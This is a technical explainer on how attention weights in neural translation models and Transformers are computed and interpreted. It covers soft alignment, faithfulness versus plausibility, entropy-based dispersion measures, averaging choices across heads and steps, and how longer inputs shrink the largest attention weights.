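# Interpreting attention and soft alignment distributions in neural sequence models

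## How attention works and what its weights are taken to mean

Attention is a computation inside neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. At each step it gives every position in a sequence a non-negative attention weight. The weights add up to one, and the network averages the vectors stored at those positions using these weights. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced the mechanism for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. It has since become the main component of the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

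Attention weights are easy to inspect because each one belongs to a particular word, whereas most numbers inside a network have no obvious meaning. Researchers can plot the weights as a heatmap with output words along one side and input words along the other. Bahdanau and colleagues included such plots with their first results and found that the pattern agreed well with their intuition about which words are translations of each other. People have since read similar heatmaps as signs of a model's confidence and as explanations of its output. In 2019, researchers began to argue openly over whether attention explains anything.

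### From scores to a weighted sum

A 2014-style translation model has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time. In earlier models, the encoder had to compress the whole sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per source word and gave the decoder a different mixture of them at every step.

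Their encoder is a pair of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. One runs forwards and the other backwards. Joining their states at word $j$ gives the vector $h_j$, which carries information about the whole sentence with an emphasis on the words around $j$. The decoder has a state of its own, $s_{i-1}$, just before it produces output word $i$. A small network compares that state with each source vector and returns a score:

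$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Here $W$, $U$ and $v$ are learned parameters. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the set sum to one. The weights then produce a context vector $c_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

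The decoder computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary from the context vector, its own state and the previous output word. Training adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the model to make the reference translations more probable. No correct values of $\alpha$ are supplied, so the model learns the weights only through their effect on those probabilities.

In one example from the 2014 paper, the model translated "the man" as "l' homme". Suppose the encoder produced the vector (2, 0) for "the" and (1, 3) for "man". These numbers and the scores below are invented, and the real vectors had 2,000 components.

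| Output word | Score, "the" | Score, "man" | Weight, "the" | Weight, "man" | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l' | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (1.73, 0.81) |
| homme | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | (1.05, 2.86) |

For "l'", the exponentials of the scores 2 and 1 are 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 10.11, gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the context vector is 0.73 times (2, 0) plus 0.27 times (1, 3). The weight on "man" is useful because French translates "the" as "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the following word. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their model used both English words when it produced "l'".

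The vector for "the" may already hold some information about "man", since the backward network processed "man" first. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that a position's weight therefore applies to the word in its context, not to the word alone.

### Soft and hard alignment

Bahdanau and colleagues called their weights a soft alignment, in contrast to the hard word alignments of statistical machine translation, the approach that neural networks displaced. A word alignment is a set of links between source words and their counterparts in the translation, and it is hard because each link is either present or absent. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes the usual restriction that each source word links to exactly one target word, or to an artificial null word if it has no counterpart.

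Ordinary translated text does not come with links marked. The statistical models therefore treat the alignment $a$ as a hidden variable and sum over all its possible values. For a source sentence $F$ of $m$ words and a translation $E$ of $n$ words, the simplest of them, IBM Model 1, has

$$\Pr(F \mid E) = \sum_a \Pr(F, a \mid E), \qquad \Pr(F, a \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(m \mid n)}{(n+1)^m} \prod_{j=1}^{m} \Pr(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$$

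Every alignment starts out equally probable, and the model multiplies the translation probabilities of the linked words. "The man" and "l' homme" have $(2+1)^2 = 9$ possible alignments. One links "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", another links both English words to "homme", and another links both to the null word.

Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, notes that a phrase-based statistical system generates each target phrase from one source phrase, so its hard alignment links can count as an explanation of the translation. A standard neural model has no such links, and he calls it "tempting" to read the attention matrix in their place.

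The soft version has practical advantages. It can divide its weight between "the" and "man", and it handles phrases of unequal length without a null word. It can also follow changes in word order. When the 2014 model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight jumped to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time.

But soft attention is not a graded version of the same probability model. Bahdanau and colleagues suggested treating $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ translates source word $j$, which makes the context vector an expected value, but they also said that alignment in their model is not a hidden variable. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact difference. Let $z$ be the aligned position and $f$ the function that turns the selected vector into a prediction. A latent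 alignment model makes a prediction from each position and averages the predictions, $\mathbb{E}[f(x,z)]$. Soft attention averages the vectors and makes one prediction from the result, $f(x,\mathbb{E}[z])$. The two are equal when one position has all the weight. Otherwise the gap depends on how nonlinear $f$ is, and it may be large. A weight of 0.27 on "man" therefore means that the vector for "man" is multiplied by 0.27 and added to a sum that the rest of the network processes, not that the model translates from "man" with probability 0.27.

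### Heads, layers and self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrent networks and relied on attention to connect positions. In their Transformer, the position that gathers information supplies a vector called a query. Every position it can draw on supplies a key and a value. The match between query and key sets the weight, and the weight multiplies the value:

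$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. In the 2014 model, one vector, $h_j$, served as both key and value. When the two are separate, a position's key can produce a large weight even if its value adds almost nothing to the sum.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training are close to zero. Large scores also concentrate attention on fewer words. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, whereas scores of 16 and 8 give 0.9997 and 0.0003, although the same word gets the larger weight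 in both cases.

A Transformer runs several of these computations in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned transformations. They are the attention heads. The original model had eight heads per attention layer, six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and it used attention in three places:

- In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. This is the descendant of the 2014 mechanism.
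- In the encoder's self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence.
- In the decoder's self-attention, they all come from the output so far. A mask blocks later positions.

That makes 48 heads of each kind and 144 in total, where the 2014 model had one. Showing "the attention" of a Transformer therefore means choosing a layer and a head, or a way of combining them, and the choice changes the picture. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, trained a German–English Transformer with eight attention layers in the decoder and recorded the weight on ambiguous nouns at the step that translated them, taking the largest value across heads. In the first layer, most of these weights were below 0.1. They became increasingly concentrated above 0.9 up to the fifth layer, but by the eighth they were spread almost evenly across the range. Tang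 and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn to find the aligned word and the upper ones collect context from related words. A heatmap of layer five would therefore look much more like a word alignment than a heatmap of layer eight.

Most large language models keep only the decoder's masked self-attention. They have no separate encoder and so no cross-attention. The prompt and the answer form one sequence, and the model generates each new token (a word or part of a word) using all the tokens before it. BERT, an older Google model that appears in many studies of attention, keeps only the encoder, which applies self-attention to the complete input text. Li describes self-attention as alignment extended to a single sequence. The analogy is loose because most pairs of tokens in a text have no correct link that an annotator could mark.

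### Four claims in one heatmap

Researchers began interpreting the weights early on. *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015) stated that each weight reflects the contribution of a source word to an output word. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". By 2017, researchers commonly assumed that attention was equivalent to word alignment, according to *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017), which set out to test that assumption.

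A heatmap with one dark cell in every row invites four claims, which need different evidence:

1. The head is selective, meaning that most of its weight falls on a few positions.
2. It selects the right words.
3. Those words determined the output.
4. The output is correct.

Attention weights alone can establish only selectivity, which measures such as entropy quantify. Each of the other claims has failed in models whose attention was selective.

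Attention can concentrate on the wrong words. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the links from an automatic word aligner. For English–German, the source word with the largest weight matched the aligner's choice 77.2% of the time. For German–English the figure was only 14.9%, and in the sentence they plotted, the large weights were all one position away from the expected word. Both systems translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, mention that such a shift can arise from how a model computes its scores, since the weights at a given step may belong either to the word it is about to produce or to the previous one. This probably doesn't fully explain the German–English result, because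 models from the same university for four other language pairs matched the aligner between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time.

A heavily weighted token may also have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to a token that separates passages of text. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the separator's weights would have very little effect on the model's loss. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the vectors that the weights multiply, which tend to be short where the separator's weight is large.

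Large language models do something similar with the first token of a text, which receives so much attention weight that researchers call it an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink keeps the model from mixing too much information between positions. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the sink's value vectors are unusually small. But the first token may not always carry so little information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that it holds global information that shapes the output.

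A model can put most of its attention weight on the right word and still translate it wrongly. Tang and colleagues tested a Transformer on German nouns with several senses, such as "Schlange", which can mean a line of people or a snake. The model got 82% of the nouns right by automatic count and 85.5% after a manual check. The average weight on the ambiguous noun was 0.74, against 0.57 for words in general. Accuracy rose with the weight overall, and nouns with weights under 0.3 often went untranslated. But when a sense occurred fewer than 2,000 times in the training data, the model was likely to mistranslate it even if the noun had a large weight. These rare senses accounted for 80.8% of the errors. Tang and colleagues conclude that the information needed to choose between senses is mainly in the encoder's vectors.

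### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for the difference between picking sensible words and picking the words that mattered are plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

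Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though no heatmap would contain anything true about the model's reasoning. Success among users therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. They argue that agreement with human annotations cannot establish this either, because annotations record what a model should do, and a faithful explanation has to cover mistakes as well. On this view, a close match between attention and human word alignments makes the attention plausible but does not show whether it is faithful.

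Tutek and Šnajder call attention faithful when it puts most of its weight on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold attention to the same standard as explanations that a separate program constructs afterwards, even though attention seems to have an advantage because its weights take part in computing the output. They regard a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers can test, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the decision changes. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, since any explanation simplifies, so they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)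 still uses their definitions and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Correlation, AUROC and probes

Studies that relate attention to contribution or correctness use statistical tools such as the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Spearman's version compares their rank orders. For BERT's separator marker, Kobayashi and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies, so larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors.

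AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the spread of attention detects errors with an AUROC of 0.7, a random wrong output has more widely spread attention than a random right one 70% of the time.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal quantities. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, trained one to predict whether a translation of an ambiguous noun was correct, given the noun's vector. It did significantly better with the encoder's output vectors than with the vectors that represent words before the encoder adds context. A good probe score shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

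## Measuring how spread out attention is

Dispersion is how widely attention weights are spread over the available positions. Its opposite is concentration, or sharpness. Most studies measure dispersion with Shannon entropy, but "attention entropy" refers to several different calculations, and the same weights can appear perfectly concentrated under one and almost uniform under another.

### Entropy and related measures

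Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the weights that one head gives to $n$ positions at one step. Their Shannon entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all the weights are equal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a head gives the words of a five-word sentence weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy is about 0.45 nats, out of a possible $\ln 5 = 1.61$. The first word contributes only 0.09 nats, while the other four contribute 0.36, although together they have just a tenth of the weight. Small weights therefore have a large influence on Shannon entropy, which matters when a text has thousands of them.

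Several other measures use the same weights:

- The effective number of positions, $\exp(H)$, is the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy. Here it is 1.57.
- Normalised entropy, $H / \ln n$, runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.28.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from uniform is the average log ratio between the weights and equal weights of $1/n$. It simplifies to $\sum_i p_i \ln(n p_i) = \ln n - H$, which is 1.16 nats here. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses this version, so higher values mean sharper attention.
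- The largest weight is the simplest measure. Here it is 0.90.
- Rényi-2 entropy is $H_2 = -\ln \sum_i p_i^2$. Squaring makes small weights tiny, so they have much less influence. Here it is 0.21 nats, equivalent to 1.23 positions.

The table compares this distribution with three others over five words.

| Measure | 0.90 on one word, as above | 0.50 on each of two words | 0.70 on one word, 0.075 on each other | 0.20 on every word |
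|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.61 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Effective positions | 1.57 | 2 | 2.79 | 5 |
| KL from uniform | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Largest weight | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Rényi-2 entropy | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.61 |

For a fixed number of positions, the first four measures always agree on which of two distributions is more dispersed, because each can be calculated from $H$ and $n$. The other two can disagree with them. For example, the head with 0.70 on one word is more dispersed than the head that splits its weight between two words by Shannon entropy, but slightly less dispersed by Rényi-2 entropy. Neither answer is wrong. The first head puts some weight on every word, while the second puts none on three of them.

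Another option is to count the positions needed to reach a given share of the weight. Reaching 90% takes one word in the first column of the table and all five in the last. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this count alongside entropy in studying how language models learn to reason. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that the top 10,000 positions held most of the weight on average for inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

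### How easily the weights move

Dispersion also determines how strongly the weights respond to a change in the scores behind them. If $x_i$ is the score of position $i$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

The matrix of all these derivatives is the softmax Jacobian, $J$. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is

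$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

because the weights sum to one. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, derive this identity for HeadEntropy, a method of predicting whether a language model's answer is correct.

The trace of the softmax Jacobian is 0.187 for weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and 0.8 for five uniform weights. Adding 0.1 to the first word's score raises its weight from 0.900 to 0.909 when attention is concentrated and from 0.200 to 0.216 when it is uniform. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores shrink the gradients, and the trace supports this. With two words, it is 0.39 for scores of 2 and 1 but 0.0007 for scores of 16 and 8.

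Ostmeier and colleagues read a low trace as a sign that training has settled an attention pattern. They acknowledge that the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they do not measure. The trace is also a total over all positions, so it can be high even when each weight is barely sensitive to its own score. Uniform attention over 1,000 positions has a trace of 0.999, yet adding 0.1 to one score raises that position's weight only from 0.0010 to 0.0011. A single weight is most sensitive to its own score at 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25. An even split between two words has a lower trace than uniform attention over five (0.5 against 0.8), although each of its two weights is more sensitive to its own score.

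### Where the weight falls

All the measures so far stay the same if the weights change places. Swapping the 0.90 on the correct word with the weight on a wrong one leaves the entropy at 0.45, the effective number of positions at 1.57 and the trace at 0.187. Entropy therefore does not show whether a head has selected the correct word. *Head Dimension Matters* says of its own measurements that lower entropy "does not establish whether the attended positions are relevant".

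In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that two models with similar changes in attention entropy can differ greatly in how well they find relevant text. They trained small language models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Two of the designs, NSA and HiLS, attend to a limited number of selected text blocks. When the input grew to 64,000 tokens, their attention entropy changed by similarly small amounts, 0.31 nats for NSA and 0.20 for HiLS. But in a task with one planted fact, NSA ranked a block containing the fact first in at least one layer only 10% of the time, compared with 98% for HiLS.

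Attention entropy also differs from the model's uncertainty about its next word. Li and colleagues compared attention entropy with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities for 97,995 tokens and found a correlation of only −0.19. If dispersed attention meant an uncertain prediction, the correlation should be positive. This finding is at odds with van Dijk's interpretation of concentrated attention as stronger confidence, though "not necessarily correctness". The result comes from one way of calculating attention entropy, so other layers or heads may behave differently.

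Some measures do depend on place. The Wasserstein-1 distance treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For words in a row, the distance from uniform is

$$W_1(p,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \frac{k}{n} \right|$$

With all the weight on the last of five words, the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0. With all of it on the middle word, the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2, because the weight has less far to move. Both distributions have an entropy of 0. The distance does not measure whether the attention is on the right word. Putting all the weight on the first word gives the same 2.0 as putting it all on the last, whichever word is right. Judging correctness requires outside information, such as a human word alignment.

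Two papers on detecting hallucinations in machine translation use the name "Wass-to-Unif" for different distances. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) uses the version above. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which moving weight between any two words counts the same, however far apart they are. This distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences from uniform, so attention placed entirely on one of five words scores 0.8, whichever word it is.

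A simpler way to account for position is to report entropy together with distance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, do this for models that divide an image into patches. For each patch, they average the distance to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A head with low entropy may focus on a neighbouring patch or on one at the far side of the image, and the average distance distinguishes the two cases.

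### Averaging over heads

A Transformer has so many layers, heads and steps that most studies average at some point. They can calculate the entropy of each distribution and average the results, or average the distributions first and then calculate the entropy, and the two methods can give different results.

Suppose one head puts all its weight on "the" and another puts all its weight on "man". Each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. But the average of their distributions is 0.5 on each word, which has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The gap between the two measures how much the distributions differ.

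In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They call it incorrect to average attention matrices across samples before taking the entropy, because this overestimates how dispersed each matrix is. They are right if the goal is to measure how selective a head is on a typical input. The entropy of the average instead measures how many positions the heads or inputs cover together.

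Li and colleagues average the attention distributions of all heads in a layer before computing entropy, and they describe tokens with high entropy as drawing on diffuse context. In Qwen3-8B, the main model they studied, each layer has 32 heads. If every head put all its weight on a different position, the averaged distribution would have an entropy of $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats, even though no head was diffuse. Their measure describes how widely the layer as a whole gathers information, but it cannot distinguish diffuse heads from sharp heads that attend to different positions. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy head by head and found that the pattern varied across heads and contexts, which an average over heads would hide.

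Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, average the heads and then apply a second softmax before taking the entropy. The second softmax is unnecessary because the averaged weights already sum to one, and it flattens them, which can make the entropy even harder to interpret. If all the weight is on one of five words, the second softmax puts 0.40 on that word and 0.15 on each of the others. The entropy becomes 1.50 instead of 0, close to the maximum of 1.61. With 100 words, even perfectly concentrated attention would have an entropy of 4.595, where the maximum is 4.605.

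The quantity is still largest when attention is uniform, so it can serve its original purpose of training a hate-speech classifier to spread its attention more widely. But it has almost no usable range as a measure of how concentrated attention is. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) adopted the same definition and summed the results over layers.

### Averaging over steps

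Decoding steps raise the same problem as heads. A decoder that produces five words might put all its weight on one source word at each step, moving through the five source words in turn. A second decoder might put all its weight on the same source word every time. Both have an entropy of 0 at every step, but averaging their attention distributions over the steps distinguishes them. The first decoder's average is uniform, with an entropy of 1.61, while the second's has an entropy of 0.

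| Measure | Visits five words in turn | Stuck on the middle word | Stuck on the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the step entropies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of step-averaged attention | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance of step-averaged attention from uniform, same cost for every move | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of the step distances from uniform, cost by distance | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The last two rows use the two versions of Wass-to-Unif. Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention over heads and steps, then measure the distance of that average from uniform. This separates the decoder that visits every word from the two stuck ones. Onyshchuk and colleagues measure the distance at each step, then average the distances. By that measure, the decoder that visits every word falls between the two stuck ones, so a stuck decoder can look more or less concentrated than a working one, depending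 on where it is stuck.

Onyshchuk and colleagues also measure the movement directly. One measure is the Wasserstein distance between the attention distributions at consecutive steps, which is 1 for the decoder that moves along word by word and 0 for a stuck one. Another is the entropy of how often each word receives the most weight, which is 1.61 for the moving decoder and 0 for the stuck one. Unlike the entropy of step-averaged attention, this second measure does not change if every step also has a long tail of small weights.

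Some studies take the maximum or minimum value across steps instead of the average. Ostmeier and colleagues compared all three as predictors of correct answers in six combinations of model and dataset. In five of them, the choice changed the AUROC by no more than 0.03. In the sixth, Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the AUROC was 0.95 with the average and 0.73 with the minimum.

### Length and the scale of the scores

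The maximum possible raw entropy increases with text length. In a language model that generates text from left to right, the number of visible positions grows with every token, so the maximum is 0.69 nats at the second token and 6.91 at the thousandth. A head's average entropy can therefore rise with text length even if the head stays equally selective relative to the maximum.

The softmax adds a stronger effect. Suppose all the scores lie within a range of width $r$. No weight can then be larger than $e^r/n$, which means that

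$$H(p) \geq \ln n - r$$

If the scores span a range of 5, entropy is at least 4.01 nats for 8,192 positions and 6.09 for 65,536. With the range fixed, normalised entropy approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A model can avoid this only if its scores spread further apart in longer texts or if it gives many positions zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies the second option using α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can produce weights of exactly zero. If only $k$ positions have nonzero weight, the entropy cannot exceed $\ln k$, however long the text is.

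The scale of the scores affects how spread out attention is at any sequence length. Zayed and colleagues multiply all the scores by a factor $\beta$ after training to adjust how concentrated the attention is. In the five-word example, halving the scores raises the entropy from 0.45 to 1.20 and doubling them lowers it to 0.03, but the ranking of the words by attention weight stays the same.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of length in a model with ordinary softmax attention. They kept the final tokens the same and only added earlier text, so any change came from the longer context. Mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, or from roughly 85 effective positions to 1,180. The maximum possible entropy rose by only 2.08 nats, which does not explain the full increase of 2.63. Normalised entropy also rose, from 0.49 to 0.64. Scaling up the queries in longer texts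 to sharpen the attention raised accuracy on a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens from 4% to 97%. Dispersion was therefore part of the reason this model failed, whereas NSA failed while its entropy stayed stable.

Dividing entropy by $\ln n$ is the usual correction for length. Gupta and colleagues needed it because one of their datasets gave the model 4 positions and the other gave it 35, so the maximum entropy was about 2.6 times as high for the second. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, divides by the logarithm of the tokenised length for the same reason. Li and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of visible positions, which they say removes the "mechanical growth" of entropy with context.

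Dividing entropy by its maximum, $\ln n$, keeps the upper limit at 1, but the normalised score still depends on text length. Equal weight on $k$ out of $n$ positions gives $\ln k / \ln n$. A head that spreads its weight evenly over ten positions scores 0.50 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.25 in a text of 10,000, so it seems to become sharper although it still uses ten positions. A head that spreads its weight evenly over half the positions rises from 0.85 to 0.92. A score of 0.50 corresponds to equal weight on $\sqrt{n}$ positions, so both the number and the share of positions it represents change with text length.

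The other measures also depend on input length. When all the weight is on one position, the KL divergence from uniform is $\ln n$, which increases with length, while the entropy stays at 0. When all the weight is on the last word, the Wasserstein distance from uniform is $(n-1)/2$, which is 2 for five words and 24.5 for fifty. Comparing inputs of equal length avoids the problem. When that is impossible, the effective number of positions together with $n$ is easier to interpret than a single normalised score.

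### Tokens and special positions

Suppose a tokeniser splits the word with a weight of 0.90 into three tokens with weights of 0.30 each. The entropy rises from 0.45 to 1.44 nats and the normalised entropy from 0.28 to 0.74, although each word's total weight is unchanged. If one of the three tokens keeps the whole 0.90 and the other two get nothing, the entropy stays at 0.45 but the normalised entropy falls to 0.23, because there are now seven positions. Summing the weights within each word before calculating the entropy removes both effects.

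The word whose attention a study measures may also be split into several tokens, each with its own attention distribution. Attanasio and colleagues average the entropies of these distributions.

Special tokens can change the result even more. If the position with 0.90 is an attention sink, the head looks sharp only because of the sink. Removing the sink and rescaling the other four weights to sum to one gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Their normalised entropy is 0.92, so the head is almost uniform over the actual words. The rescaled figure does not show that those words received only a tenth of the weight, so the sink's share and the entropy of the rest are more informative together than either is alone.

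Researchers differ in which tokens they remove before measuring how spread out attention is. Santiago Toledo and Martínez remove the classification token, which has no location in the image, and rescale the remaining attention weights. Attanasio and colleagues remove the padding that fills up short inputs but keep other special tokens.

### What a report of attention entropy must state

For the two heads that always attend to different words, the measured spread depends heavily on the definition. The table shows the results of applying five published procedures to these heads, for a five-word text with no special tokens.

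| Study | Procedure | Result for the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Entropy of each head, then the average | 0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | The same, divided by the maximum | 0 |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | Entropy of each head, divided by the maximum | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of the heads, then entropy divided by the maximum | 0.43 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Average of the heads, second softmax, then entropy | 1.58 |

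To interpret a figure for attention entropy, a reader needs to know:

- **Which weights it describes.** This includes the type of attention, the layers and heads, and how the researchers chose them. Boito, Villavicencio and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating Alignment Interpretability for Low-resource NMT*, report a normalised entropy of 0.49 for a recurrent translation model and 0.74 for a Transformer. The Transformer's figure comes from the head with the lowest entropy, so its typical head was more dispersed than the comparison suggests.
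- **What counts as a position.** The report should give $n$ and say how it treats split words, padding, special tokens and positions that the model cannot see. Some efficient models attend to compressed blocks instead of tokens. For NSA, Hu and colleagues spread the weight of each compressed block over its tokens, which raises the entropy by up to the logarithm of the block size.
- **The exact formula.** This covers the base of the logarithm, any divisor and any change to the weights beforehand. An entropy of 0.45 nats is 0.65 bits. Boito and colleagues use the sentence length as the base, which gives normalised entropy directly.
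- **What was averaged, and in which order.** The report should name the steps, heads, layers and inputs, and say whether it averages distributions or entropies.
- **How much the values vary.** A mean of 0.5 may come from heads that all score about 0.5 or from equal numbers near 0 and 1.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* gives most of this information. It uses 300 examples at each of two lengths and counts only visible positions. It averages entropy over the examples, layers, query heads and three selected steps in the answer, then reports the mean and standard deviation across three training runs.

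## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

An attention weight is only one factor in how much a position contributes to the output. The weights sum to one across all positions, so the size of each depends on how many positions there are. Each weight then multiplies a vector whose magnitude varies, and after the first layer that vector holds information from several words. A position with a large weight can therefore contribute much less than one with a small weight.

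### Longer inputs push the weights down

Softmax gives every position some weight, so each added token takes a little from the rest. Suppose the scores of $n$ positions span a range of at most $D$. The largest possible weight occurs when one position has the top score and all the others share the bottom score:

$$\alpha_{\max} \leq \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) derives this bound and calls the effect attention fading. The table shows the limit for $D = 5$.

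| Positions | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible weight | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |

With 10,000 positions, the favoured token still has 148 times the weight of any other, but that weight is only 0.0146, so its cell in a heatmap would look almost blank. Relative to an even split, the head is more selective than with 100 positions. The favoured token's weight is now 146 times the uniform weight of 1/10,000, compared with 60 times the uniform weight of 1/100 when its weight was 0.60.

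Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention scores in any Transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers stay within a fixed range, however long the text. Every attention weight therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the text length $n$ grows.

The proof covers every head that attends to the whole text, but it does not establish how long the text must be before a given head loses its sharpness. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the score ranges in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, ran from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69. At that length, the most weight a head could give one token is about 0.07 with the average range and 0.998 with the widest. The theorem places no practical limit on heads with ranges as wide as 32.74, the widest in the larger Gemma 7B, which would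 allow a weight of one half on one token in a text of more than 100 trillion tokens.

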